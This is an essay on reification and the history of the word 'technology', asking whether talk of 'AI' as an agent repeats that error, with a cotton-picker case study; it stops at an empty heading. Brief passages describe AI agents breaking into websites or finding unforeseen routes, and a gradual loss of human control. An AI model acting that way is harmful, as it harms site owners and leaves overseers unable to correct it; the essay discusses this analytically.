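# "Technology" as a Reifying Abstraction, and Whether "AI" as an Agent Repeats the Error

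## The question and the words it needs

"Technology is changing our lives" is a stock sentence in newspapers and political speeches. "AI is taking over functions that people used to perform" is a newer one, common in writing about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Both sentences make an abstract noun the subject of an active verb and present people as affected by the action. The reader has to work out who is doing what.

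Someone who says that technology changed her life probably has a phone in mind. A firm designed and sold it, a state licensed the network it runs on, and her employer expects her to answer messages on it at night. It is much harder to identify anything that technology itself did, as distinct from these people and their equipment. A similar statement about AI can be partly broken down in the same way. An insurer buys some software, a manager gives it the claims that six clerks used to assess, and a vendor keeps it running. But the software now assesses the claims, and nobody wrote down the rules it follows.

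Some historians of technology think the older sentence rests on a mistake. Leo Marx (2010), in *Technology*, argued that speakers treat a mass of human arrangements as a thing and then credit it with the power to act, which draws attention away from the people who decide. Whether talk of "AI" repeats the mistake depends partly on facts about the software and partly on what words such as "thing", "act" and "agent" mean.

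### Reification

Historians call the mistake reification, from the Latin *res*, a thing. The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács gave the idea its classic form in *Reification and the Consciousness of the Proletariat*, an essay in his book *History and Class Consciousness* (1923). He wrote that under capitalism "a relation between people takes on the character of a thing" and so acquires a "phantom objectivity", meaning that it looks so independent and rational that no trace of the people in it remains visible.

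Lukács built on *The Fetishism of Commodities and the Secret Thereof*, a section of Karl Marx's *Capital* (1867) that does not use the word "reification". Marx started from the fact that producers in a market economy work separately and meet only when they exchange their goods. A weaver deals with the price of a coat, not with the tailor's working day. The rate at which one person's work exchanges for another's is a relation between people, but both of them see it as a ratio between linen and coats. Once custom makes such a ratio stable, it seems to come from the goods themselves. A ton of iron and two ounces of gold then look equal in value as naturally as a pound of iron and a pound of gold are equal in weight. The ratios also change without anyone intending it, and the producers have to adapt. Marx wrote that their own social action "takes the form of the action of objects ...".

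He compared them with a medieval serf. The serf was no freer, but he knew that the days he spent on his lord's land were his own labour, and he knew who took it.

Karl Marx was concerned mainly with the economy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Georg Lukács* explains, Lukács made the far more radical claim that the commodity had become the pattern for all of society, including law, the state bureaucracy and the way people regard their own abilities. *Rethinking Reification* (Feenberg, 2011) also counts technology among Lukács's key examples, citing the factory worker who tends a self-acting machine and no longer directs the work with tools in hand.

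As an everyday case, suppose a bookshop closes and the neighbours say "the market decided". The landlord had raised the rent, many readers had switched to online sellers, the bank had declined to extend a loan, and the owner gave up. "The market" is a name for what all of them did, but the neighbours speak as if it were one more party behind the others.

Still, someone who says "the market decided" may be right about how little any one person could have done, while being wrong about what the market consists of. The landlord did not set the going rent alone, and no single reader closed the shop. Feenberg gives the example of an investor who tries to position himself well in relation to stock market trends, without imagining that he controls them. The sociologist Frédéric Vandenberghe likewise notes in *Reification*, a short history of the concept, that for Karl Marx the inversion of people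 and things was not simply an illusion, since it reflects how people are in fact connected in a competitive market.

Berger and Luckmann (1966) give a plainer version of the idea, without the theory of commodities, in *The Social Construction of Reality*. They define reification as the apprehension of human phenomena "as if they were things". People mistake what they have made for a fact of nature, a cosmic law or the will of a god, and forget that they made it.

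### Making a thing, giving it verbs, losing the people

Lukács and Berger both make the forgetting part of the definition of reification. But if reification hides people by definition, nobody can ask whether a particular sentence about "technology" or "AI" hides anyone, so it is better to use three separate words.

*Reification*, in the narrower sense, is treating human activity or relations between people as a thing that exists apart from them. *Personification* is treating a thing as if it acted, decided or wanted something. *Concealment* is the resulting omission of the people and organisations who made the decisions. Leo Marx distinguishes treating technology as a thing from making it the subject of active verbs, which he thinks makes an already hazardous concept more hazardous. Other writers do not separate the two. Vandenberghe calls reification the inverse of personification and, in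 the same sentence, describes its products as pseudo-persons with a life of their own.

A few sentences about rents show that each step can occur without the next:

- "The city's rental market is worth two billion a year." Here is a thing with a size, made out of thousands of agreements between landlords and tenants. It does nothing.
- "The market pushed rents up again in March, when the three firms that own most of the flats copied one another's increases." Now the thing has a verb, and a rather forceful one. The firms are in plain sight all the same.
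- "Rents rose in March." The firms have gone, and no personified market has taken their place.

The last sentence shows that people can be concealed without an abstract noun or a personified one, so a writer who removes every "technology drives" and "AI decides" may still hide people in other ways. The middle sentence shows only that verbs *can* leave the people visible. Experiments are needed to find out how often readers of such sentences lose sight of them.

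Another reason to be careful with the charge of reification is that almost anyone can bring it against almost anything. Vandenberghe gives "the State decides" as a typical example of reification, but he also warns that one scholar's useful category is another's reification, because social scientists do not agree on what ultimately exists. A state, however, has a cabinet, voting rules and a written record of what it resolved. Philosophers call such an organisation a *group agent* because its decision procedures make it behave like a single agent. "The ministry decided" can therefore be literally true, whereas "the market decided" cannot, or not in the same way, because a market has no procedure for deciding anything.

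An abstract subject is therefore poor evidence of a mistake. A critic also has to show that the sentence leaves out a *named actor*, meaning a person, firm or public body that could have decided otherwise and that others can ask to answer for the decision. In the bookshop case, the critic could name the landlord and the bank. If the shop had closed because several thousand strangers each bought one book fewer, the critic would have very little to uncover.

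### Three meanings of "agent"

Those who call AI an agent can reply that some software really is one. The word "agent" has at least three meanings, and people arguing about AI easily switch from one to another.

A *grammatical agent* is whatever a sentence presents as doing the action. In "1929 ruined the family," the grammatical agent is a year, though nobody thinks the year did anything.

An agent can also be a *cause*, as when chemists speak of a bleaching agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* says that agency in this very broad sense is "virtually everywhere", since things that enter into causal relations act on each other. A power loom and a fire that burns down a warehouse are both agents in this sense.

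A *goal-directed agent* is a system whose behaviour is explained by an aim and would change if another action served that aim better. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of action, a cat that stalks a bird acts in a sense that a fire does not. The cat changes course if the bird hops to another branch, but a warehouse fire does not follow the stock if the owner moves it across town.

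Philosophers disagree about what having a goal requires. The standard view ties agency to intentional action, which most of its defenders explain in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. Others recognise simpler kinds of agency in organisms that may have no mental representations. *Agency from a causal perspective*, an essay on a website for AI safety research, counts bacteria, football teams, governments and some trained programs as agents, provided they have a set of options to choose between. People are quick to see desires and intentions even in the movements of animated objects (the encyclopedia cites work by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel from 1944), so users' impression that software wants something is weak evidence that it has a goal.

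In "technology is changing our lives", "technology" is the grammatical agent. Particular machines may well cause the change, but hardly anyone, if asked, would say that technology has aims. The historians worry that the grammar leads readers to assume, without noticing, that it has something like aims. Readers could come to assume the same about AI in the same way, but in that case the assumption might be true.

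Even then, a goal-directed agent need not be a named actor. A cat has goals, but nobody holds it responsible for killing a bird. If software turned out to pursue goals in the fullest sense, we would still have to ask separately who should answer for what it did.

### Trained systems, chatbots and AI agents

An old-fashioned payroll program follows rules that a programmer wrote for each case. A *trained system* gets its behaviour from optimisation on data and feedback. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, describes this process for today's general-purpose systems. The model at the core of such a system consists of layers of simple calculating units, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection between them. During training, developers run examples through the model. When its output is wrong, an algorithm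 adjusts the weights to improve the model's performance. The first stage, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. In the next stage, post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checks approve of, penalises the others, and adjusts the weights accordingly.

No programmer picks the individual weights, and even the developers have a poor understanding of how the finished model works. But people do collect and filter the data, label examples, and decide what will count as a good answer. When the trained system later assesses a particular insurance claim, it may be impossible to trace the result back to any one of these decisions. The designer of a loom, by contrast, could explain every movement it makes.

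A model is also only one part of what people use. The report's example is GPT-5 and ChatGPT, by now an older pair of products. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access. A person who complains that "the AI" gave a wrong answer may be blaming the weights, the filter, or a web page that the system retrieved.

A *chatbot* produces text, while an *AI agent* is a model that also takes actions with tools, over many steps, towards a goal that a user has usually stated in ordinary language. Suppose a customer wants her money back for a broken kettle. A chatbot writes a paragraph about the shop's refund policy, and a clerk does the rest. An AI agent with access to the shop's mailbox and payment system can open her complaint, look up the order, issue the refund and send her a confirmation, working out each step from the result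 of the one before.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys 30 widely used products. To be included, a system had to work with little supervision, plan towards a broad objective, change things outside the conversation, and cope with loosely worded tasks. In practice this meant, among other things, that it could reliably use its tools at least three times without step-by-step instructions and could write to a computer as well as read from it. Chatbots and agents also differ in how they cause harm. A chatbot often does damage when a person acts on what it wrote, whereas an agent can do damage directly, for instance by breaking into a website.

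Staufer and colleagues expressly decline to conclude that the name "AI agent" settles the matter. They use "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computational processes, and they grant that such words may mislead readers and obscure the people and institutions around the software. Nearly all of the 30 products in their survey run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, but other firms make many of the products. The refund for the kettle may involve the developer of the model, the maker of the agent, the shop that installed it and the customer who wrote in.

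### Two answers

One answer to the question about the two sentences is that "AI" repeats the error made with "technology". People often use "AI" as a mass noun, like "water", for everything of the kind rather than any particular system. On this view the noun covers chips, data, contracts, firms and their staff, and "takes over" is a misleading verb for what managers do when they hand work to software. One can check this with a *rewriting test*, which replaces the abstract subject with named actors to see what, if anything, is left unexplained. If the answer is right, "the insurer's claims director moved the clerks' work to a vendor's software" should leave nothing out.

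The other answer is that trained systems make the words literally true. A loom did not look for another way to finish the cloth when the thread broke. An AI agent that meets an obstacle may try a different route, perhaps one that neither its developer nor its user had thought of. A full account would then need at least one sentence with the system as the subject of an active verb, meant literally. The historians' lesson would therefore not apply to these systems, even if they are right about looms and railways.

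These answers conflict less than they seem to. A particular system might pursue a goal even if "AI" in general pursues nothing, much as a dog may chase a car although animal life does not chase cars. Even if a system does pursue a goal, the director who installed it is still an agent too.

The choice of grammatical subject matters in practice when writing about *gradual loss of control*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In the gradual version, firms, ministries and courts give AI systems one task after another, each time for a reason that looks sensible, until people have little influence left over their own institutions. If "AI" is the subject of that account, the remedy depends mainly on how developers build the systems, but if the firms and ministries are the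 subject, much of it depends on people who can still refuse to hand over the next task.

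## How "technology" came to name a thing

The word "technology", as used in "technology is changing our lives", is newer than many of the machines it now describes. In James Watt's day, the word was rare and meant a branch of learning, much as "musicology" means the study of music. Leo Marx traces how the name of a study became the name of a thing, and he thinks this change explains why the word misleads people today.

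The word joins the Greek *techne*, an art or craft, to the ending "-ology". It entered English in the seventeenth century, when it meant either a treatise on the mechanic arts (trades such as weaving or metalworking) or the study of them. Few people used it. Nightingale (2014) notes that Thomas Blount left the word out of the first edition of his dictionary of "hard words" and added it to the second in 1661, and that Samuel Johnson had no entry for it in 1755. In Cornell University's archive of 100,000 nineteenth-century documents, "technology" occurs only 34 times before 1840, 31 of them in a single book. In the 1860s it occurs 149 times, while "invention" occurs 24,957 times.

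Jacob Bigelow, a physician and botanist who lectured at Harvard on applied science, published *Elements of Technology* in 1829. For well over a century, historians took his title for the first modern use of the word. Leo Marx still thought so in 1997, when he published the first version of his essay and called Bigelow far ahead of his time. In the 2010 revision, he wrote that he and several other scholars had been wrong. "Technology" in the title names the subject a student will learn, as "chemistry" does in *Elements of Chemistry*. Readers who know the modern sense can easily misread it because the book is about machines. Bigelow rarely used the word in the lectures themselves, and he renamed the book *The Useful Arts* in 1840.

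Leo Marx admitted in 1997 that he had not examined the original sources comprehensively. The historian Eric Schatzberg later did much of that work. In *Technik Comes to America* (2006), he dated the change of meaning to the early twentieth century. He then expanded the article into a book, *Technology: Critical History of a Concept* (2018), which begins with the ancient Greeks.

In *What is technology?*, a review essay on Schatzberg's book, Agar recounts Schatzberg's explanation of how the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got its name. William Barton Rogers proposed it in 1860, the year before the institute was founded. He had probably heard the word on a visit to Edinburgh, where the university briefly had a chair of technology on a German model. German professors such as Johann Beckmann had been teaching *Technologie* since the eighteenth century as a systematic description of crafts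 and industries. Schatzberg suspects that the Americans liked the word mainly because it sounded learned and foreign.

For decades afterwards, writers rarely used the word "technology" where a modern reader would expect it. Arnold Toynbee, lecturing on the Industrial Revolution in 1880 and 1881, spoke of "mechanical discoveries", "improvements" and "inventions". Karl Marx came close to the modern idea when he called for a critical history of technology in a footnote to *Capital*, but in the chapter itself he mostly wrote "machinery". The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* of 1911 had no entry on technology, though its article on technical education mentioned the word as a possible substitute for "technical".

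### The "semantic void"

Leo Marx thinks that by the 1840s Americans lacked an adequate name for something they were seeing, a gap he calls a semantic void. His main example is a speech Senator Daniel Webster gave on 17 November 1847 in Lebanon, New Hampshire, at the opening of a new stretch of the Northern Railroad. Webster told the crowd that the era was "altogether new" and almost miraculous. He said that steam power crossed the land, electricity carried messages, and only God knew what would come next, but he found no general word for what the railroad and the telegraph had in common. Thomas Carlyle had confidently named the era the Age of Machinery in 1829, but in Leo Marx's view "machinery" was no longer adequate.

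One trouble with the term "mechanic arts" was its low standing. It called to mind men with dirty hands at a workbench, and educated people since antiquity had ranked such work below the fine arts, so it did not suit Webster, who wanted to honour the railroad. He also held a newer view of progress than the founders of the republic. Benjamin Franklin and Thomas Jefferson celebrated inventions as means to a freer and more just society, and Franklin declined a patent on his stove because he thought people who profit from others' inventions should share their own. Webster, who spoke for factory owners and financiers, treated the railroad as progress in itself.

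Webster's speech is weaker evidence of a gap in the language than Leo Marx suggests, because ceremonial orators often declare that words fail them, and he himself identifies the device in Webster's closing lines. Toynbee's lectures are better evidence, since a historian of industry had every reason to use a general term if he knew one. But Toynbee managed without the word "technology" throughout the course. Henry Adams also managed without it in 1907, when he described the sudden acceleration of invention in terms of "energy", "power" and "forces". Leo Marx finds Adams's words more accurate than "technology", which displaced them, so it is hard to believe that writers badly needed a replacement.

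Schatzberg accepts that there was a void but attributes it to the narrowing of older words. "Art" once covered everything from painting to shipbuilding, until writers in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries increasingly kept it for the fine arts. Scientists such as John Tyndall described industry as the application of pure science and so claimed credit for its achievements. Neither "art" nor "applied science" left much room for the skill of a mechanic who had never studied physics. David Nye (2021), reviewing the book in the journal *Technology and Culture*, quotes its conclusion that these changes served "to remove human agency from the discourse of industrial modernity". Unlike "art", which implies an artisan, "applied science" suggests that industry is mainly the product of science.

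On Schatzberg's account, descriptions of industry were already leaving out craftsmen and mechanics while "technology" was still an obscure word. Leo Marx is concerned mainly with the omission of a different group, the owners, managers and officials who decide how others will use a machine.

### The railroad and its parts

Leo Marx's better argument for a void concerns the size of the new arrangements. A spinning jenny or a power loom was a more or less self-contained machine. To run a railroad, people needed a great deal besides the locomotive:

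- other equipment, from wagons and signals to bridges, stations and a huge network of track
- a corporation with a large amount of capital
- specialised knowledge, such as railroad engineering and telegraphy
- a trained workforce of engineers, firemen, telegraphers, brakemen and conductors, big enough to keep trains moving day and night all year
- new rules and institutions, including standard track gauges and a national system of time zones

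The locomotive is a small but essential part of the railroad system, and it is the part everyone can see. Leo Marx observes that people who call such a system a technology usually have the equipment in mind, just as they represent nuclear technology by a reactor and information technology by a computer.

Suppose a town on a railroad line starts setting its clocks by the railroad's timetable instead of local noon, and a resident remarks that railroad technology has changed how the town keeps time. This is true of the whole railroad system, which includes the managers who wanted a single timetable and the officials who agreed to it, but it is false of the locomotive. If the resident pictures the locomotive when she says this, she credits a machine with what those people did. This is reification without personification, because she need not imagine that the locomotive wanted anything.

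A similar inventory for the car has no obvious end. It includes the engine, the chassis, assembly lines, engineers, shareholders and dealers. Leo Marx asks whether it should also include road builders, glass and rubber makers, mines and the global oil industry. The car once provided perhaps a sixth of American jobs. Marx concludes that estimating the "impact" of automotive technology on society is like estimating the impact of the bones on the body, since neither can be separated from the other. This slightly overstates the problem. We can ask what a new motorway did to a village, because the village was there first and the motorway has clear boundaries. Such questions can be answered as long as someone specifies what the technology includes.

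In the 1997 essay, Leo Marx attributed the word's success largely to this vagueness. A speaker could use "technology" for a device, a company or an entire industry without saying which. The word also sounded clean, suggesting educated men watching dials in a control room, which helped engineers gain a place in universities. Marx's explanation is plausible, but vagueness cannot be the whole explanation, because English had another abstract word for the same purpose. Nye calls "technics" a rich competitor from 1870 until the 1930s, but hardly anyone uses it now.

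### Veblen, Beard and a German word

German had two words for what English speakers eventually called "technology". *Technologie* meant the study of the practical arts. *Technik*, as Schatzberg explains, came in the second half of the nineteenth century to mean the practical arts as a whole, especially those of engineers and modern industry. Engineers promoted the term because they wanted educated Germans to count their work as part of *Kultur*, the nation's higher achievements, and not as mere *Zivilisation*. Social scientists then asked how *Technik* and culture affect each other, and Werner Sombart answered in 1911 that each influenced the other.

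The American economist Thorstein Veblen read this literature and, in the early 1900s, translated *Technik* as "technology". The English word had named a field of study, and it now took on the German word's meaning, the thing studied. Veblen held that "the machine technology" set modern life apart from the old order, and that people who worked with machines would learn to think in terms of cause and effect. He made the machine the grammatical agent when he wrote, "The machine throws out anthropomorphic habits of thought."

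Leo Marx connects Veblen with the hope that engineers might replace politicians in making social policy, but Schatzberg considers Veblen's concept of technology sophisticated and ahead of its time. He blames later readers who missed its subtleties. His main example of such a reader is Charles Beard, a leading American historian of the 1920s. Beard declared in 1926 that technology "marches in seven-league boots" from conquest to conquest, demolishing outdated factories on the way. His description omits the owners who decided to replace those factories.

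Beard's view is a form of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and that society has to follow. If Schatzberg is right, the word alone did not lead people to this belief, since Veblen also used it and meant something subtler. But Veblen seems closer to determinism in the passages that Leo Marx quotes, where the machine "compels" the workman to adapt to his work.

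Historians differ by a couple of decades about when the word "technology" entered everyday speech. Leo Marx dates this to the 1930s, while Agar and Nye, following Schatzberg, place it around the middle of the twentieth century or later. Tympas (2015), in *On the Hazardousness of the Concept 'Technology'*, agrees with the earlier date and thinks it significant.

Tympas accepts that the concept is hazardous but would drop the idea of a void, which suggests that industry changed and language had to catch up. He connects the spread of the word with the growth of industrial capitalism, from separate steam-driven factories to mass production and electric power networks. In the same years, Frederick Taylor's "scientific management" was supposed to extract skill from workers and build it into rules and machines. An employer who could present the machine as the source of value could pay less for skill.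 Supporters of a related movement, technocracy, wanted engineers to run the government. The movement's reputation suffered after the crash of 1929, which happened under Herbert Hoover, an engineer. Tympas argues that technocracy's ideals survived under the name "technology", which had no obvious politics.

The timing fits his argument, and he identifies people who gained from the new way of speaking, which Leo Marx's version does not. But he names no employer or official who chose the word for that purpose. Taylor's readers could have accepted all his claims about skill even if the word had never spread beyond Germany.

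Wilson (2024), in *Eric Schatzberg, Technology*, praises Schatzberg's book as a landmark but asks whether such a common word, with so many meanings, can have a single line of descent centred on Veblen. He would give more weight to Britain, which had its own engineers and technical schools, and a long tradition of writing about mechanism, from Carlyle to William Morris. He also expects readers who know computational methods to complain about Schatzberg's use of Google Ngrams, a tool that charts how often words occur in scanned books. Any such count, including the one from Cornell, is limited because it treats Bigelow's "technology" and Beard's as the same word.

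### Three meanings and a dispute about means

Schatzberg finds three main meanings of "technology" in use today. According to his publisher's summary, scholars' definitions cover everything from steelmaking to singing. If technology means the *industrial arts*, it includes steelmaking, both the furnaces and the workers' skills. If it means *applied science*, it includes only what engineers derive from chemistry and physics, which leaves out much of what an experienced steelworker knows. If it means *technique*, it includes any systematic way of achieving a result, including those singers use.

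A minister who promises that technology will solve the housing shortage might mean prefabricated walls, research grants, or a quicker procedure for issuing building permits. Her listeners cannot tell, and she may not have decided. According to Nye, the scholars who established the history of technology as a field in 1958 also struggled for decades with the same three definitions, and seemed unaware that the concept had a history.

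Schatzberg also sorts writers into two traditions. On the *instrumental* view, technology is a value-neutral set of means to ends that other people choose. He traces this view to Aristotle, who ranked knowing how to make things below knowing how to live well. On the *humanistic*, or cultural, view, technology is a creative activity that expresses the values of the people who do it. He favours the humanistic view and thinks the instrumental one encourages determinism. If engineers merely find the most efficient means to a given end, their work doesn't appear to involve choices that anyone could dispute.

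Agar expects the book to remain the standard work for many years, but he rejects this part of it. He finds the humanistic definition almost useless because it is so broad: nearly every human practice involves material things at some point. He also denies that people who see technology as a means must be determinists. Someone who sees trams and bicycles as two means of crossing a city still has to choose between them, and may decide that nobody needs to cross it faster.

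Leo Marx's history gives Agar some support. Franklin and Jefferson saw inventions as means, so they could ask what an invention was for. Leo Marx thinks the trouble began when Webster's generation started to treat the means as the goal, although he too complains that people now rely too much on instrumental standards.

Leo Marx and Schatzberg disagree most sharply about whether the word is worth keeping. In 1997 Marx wrote that technology is "not an entity at all", because it is neither a particular thing nor a distinct unit, and that we cannot say what the word means. Schatzberg agrees that the definitions are a mess, but he rejects the proposal to give up the word and ends his book with a manifesto for rehabilitating it.

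Agar's own definition of technology, "designed, material means to an end", suggests that Leo Marx gave up too early. It excludes prayers and swimming strokes, which need no equipment, and the ground we stand on, which nobody designed. A historian could use this definition, but it doesn't establish what the word means in newspapers, where Leo Marx sees the danger.

### What a late word can show

The things now called "technology" had real effects before the word named them, so its recent origin does not show that technology changed nothing. People breathed oxygen before any chemist named it, and Newton died more than a century before the word "scientist" appeared in 1834. Steam engines likewise pumped water out of mines whatever their owners called them, and railroads changed the landscape.

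Historians guard against this mistake by separating the concepts people had in the past from the concepts scholars use to describe them. Agar makes this distinction, so he can speak of technology in the Stone Age. Tympas is more cautious and asks anyone who writes about ancient technology to say what the ancient equivalent was. He has seen engineers in modern Greece skip this step, claim that ancient Athens owed its glory to its technological infrastructure, and use the claim to promote their own plans for the city.

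The late date does show that the grouping is optional. Americans in 1847 could discuss engines, railroad companies and telegraph lines without grouping them under one heading. Once the heading exists, people act on it. A university founds a department of technology or a government writes a technology policy, and things that once had little in common are funded from the same budget.

Technology's lack of clear boundaries is also a weak objection. Agriculture lacks them too, yet "agriculture uses most of the region's water" probably misleads nobody, because everyone knows that farmers use it.

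The word's history, then, is not enough for Leo Marx to call it hazardous. He also has to show that people who hear "technology" think of the equipment and forget who controls it, and do so more readily than if they had heard "railroads" or "machinery". He believes that the word breeds fatalism and a sense of political impotence, especially when writers make it the subject of active verbs. But his evidence for how people talk is, by his own description, an unscientific survey of public language. It turned up items such as a 1997 issue of the *New York Times Magazine* on "What Technology Is Doing to Us", which is evidence of how editors write but does not establish what their readers conclude.

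The comparison with older words is also awkward for his argument. Webster left out the railroad's directors and stockholders when he described "the solid land traversed by steam power". The historian Alan Trachtenberg describes Americans later in the century to whom the machine seemed the prime cause of a new abundance of goods. People could lose sight of those behind the machines well before they had the modern word. But "technology" is so broad a subject that a doubtful reader can't look up who owns it, as she could with the Northern Railroad.

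## How a tool becomes the subject of a sentence

Daniel Webster left the railroad's owners out of his speech without describing the railroad as doing anything. Leo Marx thinks the hazard grows when speakers do describe technology as acting. Treating technology as a thing already draws attention to the equipment. Saying that it "changes our lives" or "takes us" in some direction also makes it seem to start events by itself.

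Marx expects several harms from this. In a capitalist economy, most technologies are legal property, and their owners, or managers or officials with an owner's powers, decide who may use them and for what. Talk about what technology is doing gives people no reason to look into these complicated legal relations. Marx also thinks such talk relieves citizens of difficult decisions and makes them feel more politically powerless. And when people see technology as the main force shaping the future, they tend to judge a plan by whether it is practical and cheap, and neglect moral and political standards. A town council that hears "face recognition is coming" may compare suppliers before anyone has asked whether the police should have it.

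Marx offers headlines as evidence, and Schneider's *Shells and peripherals* adds a teacher's impression. Schneider's students speak of technology as a god-like force, mostly meaning what happens on their phones and laptops, and he fears that speaking this way shrinks their sense of agency. He may be right, but the students could also feel powerless because a few large companies run most of what they use. Only experiments that vary the wording can separate the two explanations.

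Leo Marx makes his strongest claim about technology in general: "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen." He argues that people have devised some technology for everything they make or do, so it makes little sense to credit technology with a particular event. For example, a family that picked cotton by hand in 1930 used hoes and long canvas sacks, which are also technology. Saying "technology ended hand-picking" therefore explains nothing, because people used technology both before and after the change.

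This is a strong argument against using "technology" as a mass noun, but it does not apply to a particular machine, which may be absent one year and present the next. Yet Marx also objects to making machines the subjects of sentences. His example is the stock statement that the mechanical cotton picker changed farming across the South and "set off the Great Migration", in which Black farm workers moved to cities in the North. Here he has to rely on his other complaint, that the sentence diverts attention from the people responsible.

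### Cranes and pitchforks

English speakers accept only some tools as subjects. *Instrument Subjects Are Agents or Causers* (Alexiadou and Schäfer 2006) discusses a pair of sentences from the linguist Beth Levin. Although John can load a truck with a crane or a pitchfork, "the crane loaded the truck" sounds right and "the pitchfork loaded the truck" does not.

The same contrast appears in German, Dutch and Greek. A doctor can cure a patient with camomile or with a scalpel, but only the camomile can be the subject of "cured the patient". Camomile keeps working without the doctor, whereas a scalpel works only while she moves it. Alexiadou and Schäfer conclude that a tool makes a good subject if people can think of it as acting without constant human control, much as a storm does. "The axe broke the window" sounds odd unless the speaker adds that the axe fell off a shelf.

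Somebody still had to give the patient the camomile, but in this analysis that is a fact about the world rather than about the structure of the sentence. A speaker can therefore leave that person out without breaking a rule of grammar or saying anything false.

A tool can also become the subject when the speaker is contrasting it with other tools. A key doesn't work by itself, but "*this* key opened the door" is acceptable because something about this key, as opposed to the others, explains the result. Similarly, a pocket calculator can extract a square root, unlike a pencil. These judgements are subtle, and Alexiadou and Schäfer relied on a handful of speakers, including themselves. *Re-Examining Instrumental Subjects from an Empirical Stance* (Grimm and de Marneffe, 2008) tested a related account against sentences that people had produced, and the account generally held up.

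The verb also affects whether a tool can be the subject. In Italian, as in English, poison can kill Carlo but cannot murder him, because murder requires an intention. In *What Makes an Agent an Agent*, Suozzi, Lebani and Maggiolini (2025) wrote 39 pairs of Italian sentences such as "The fisherman caught the fish with a net" and "The net caught the fish". They asked 93 people to rate how far each participant in the event had certain properties. The raters judged that tools in subject position caused a change, but volition and sentience remained characteristic of typical agents such as the fisherman.

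This is some evidence that an active verb alone does not make people imagine a will. But everyone knows what a net is and who usually holds it, which is not true of "technology" in a headline. The raters were also not asked who was responsible for the catch, so the study does not show whether the wording led them to overlook the fisherman.

The mechanical cotton picker is more like a crane than a pitchfork. A driver steers it along the rows, while its rotating spindles, moistened and barbed, pull the cotton from the plants. "The machine picked the field" is therefore good English and literally true. "The machine set off the Great Migration" is also good English, because "set off", unlike "murder", needs only a cause as its subject, but whether it is true depends on much more than what happens in a field.

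### Rewriting the cotton-picker sentence

The rewriting test begins by dividing such a sentence into the separate events it covers. For each event, one asks who could have decided otherwise, and when, and adds those people to the account. The machine's contribution is whatever the same people, with the same aims, could not have done without it. Leo Marx does not apply this test to his own example. He says the sentence hides the human relations behind the upheaval, but not whose they were.

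The dates alone cast doubt on the sentence. Historians usually place the start of the Great Migration around 1916, when northern factories lacked workers because the First World War had cut off immigration from Europe. The migration sped up after 1940, and according to Living History Farm's *Cotton Harvesting*, the South's rural Black population fell by 21 per cent between 1940 and 1950. But International Harvester began commercial production of its cotton picker only in April 1948, so the machine cannot have started a migration that was already three decades old.

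The machine could still have driven a later part of the migration. *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (Heinicke and Grove, 2008) measures how fast the machine spread by when it first harvested 10 per cent of a state's cotton and how long it then took to reach 90 per cent. The table gives the paper's regional averages and, calculated from them, the approximate year the machine reached 90 per cent.

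| Region | 10% of the crop | Years from 10% to 90% | 90% of the crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| West (including California and Arizona) | 1951 | 11 | about 1962 |
| Delta states (including Mississippi and Arkansas) | 1953 | 14 | about 1967 |
| Southeast (including Georgia and the Carolinas) | 1960 | 9 | about 1969 |

In the 1940s, people picked nearly all of the South's cotton by hand. Machine picking spread in the Delta states in the 1950s but still accounted for less than a tenth of the harvest in the Southeast, where most of the switch to machines took place in the 1960s.

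Some of the people who belong in the account acted well before then. Under the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, the federal government paid cotton growers to plant less. Sharecroppers, families who farmed a plot in return for part of the crop, did much of the work, so a landowner who planted fewer acres needed fewer of them. He also had a reason to replace those who remained with day labourers, who had no claim to a share of the government's payment. The census counted about 776,000 sharecroppers in the South in 1930 and 541,000 in 1940. The Depression and the tractor contributed to the decline, but Heinicke and Grove report the economic historian Gavin Wright's view that federal farm programmes displaced tenants. In his account, New Deal legislation encouraged people to leave the South, the war made labour scarcer still, and the mechanical picker emerged in response, which would make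 migration partly a cause of the machine.

John Rust invented a practical cotton picker in the 1930s, and many people expected it to throw millions out of work. But according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas, his company could not finance commercial production and went bankrupt. In 1943 the War Production Board refused to let International Harvester build a factory for its own model. But in 1946 Congress funded a project to adapt every stage of cotton growing to the machine. Plant breeders, chemists and engineers at public research stations worked on it with private firms.

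The planters still had to decide whether to buy mechanical pickers. *Better Opportunities or Worse* (Grove and Heinicke, 2003) describes two of the largest operations in the region. The Hopson plantation in Mississippi picked all its cotton with experimental machines from 1944, while Lee Wilson and Company, with 50,000 acres in Arkansas, did not start using machines until the late 1950s. In South Carolina, between 75 and 100 growers bought pickers in 1950 in case they ran short of workers, but went on harvesting by hand. Some planters felt obliged to keep their workers, so they used machines only to replace those who left.

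Other planters campaigned for mechanisation. In *Lay Down the Shovel and Hoe*, Jerome (2020) studies the Delta Council, an organisation of Mississippi reformers who promoted the new methods. They promised shared prosperity but also wanted to preserve racial segregation, and only the region's elite prospered.

The federal government intervened again in 1956 with the Soil Bank, a programme that paid farmers to put cotton land under grass. In 1958 farmers withdrew 4.9 million acres, equal to 29 per cent of the land under cotton in 1956, so there was no cotton to pick on those acres, by hand or by machine.

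The migrants themselves also made decisions. Many left for better-paid and steadier work in northern cities, and to escape segregation. Marx's stock sentence leaves out their decisions as well as those of the planters, since it treats them only as people whom a machine set in motion. A version with named actors might read:

*From about 1916, Black southerners moved north for work and to escape segregation, in larger numbers after 1940. From 1933, the federal government paid landowners to grow less cotton, and many landowners dismissed tenants. After the war, Congress paid for research on mechanised cotton growing and International Harvester sold a machine that worked. Planters bought it at different times, mostly as it became cheaper than hand labour, and stopped hiring pickers. Some of those pickers then left as well.*

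This version is much longer than the original and still leaves things out. But it describes several decisions that the reader can dispute, and it says only that *some* of the pickers left because of the machine.

### How economists divide the causes

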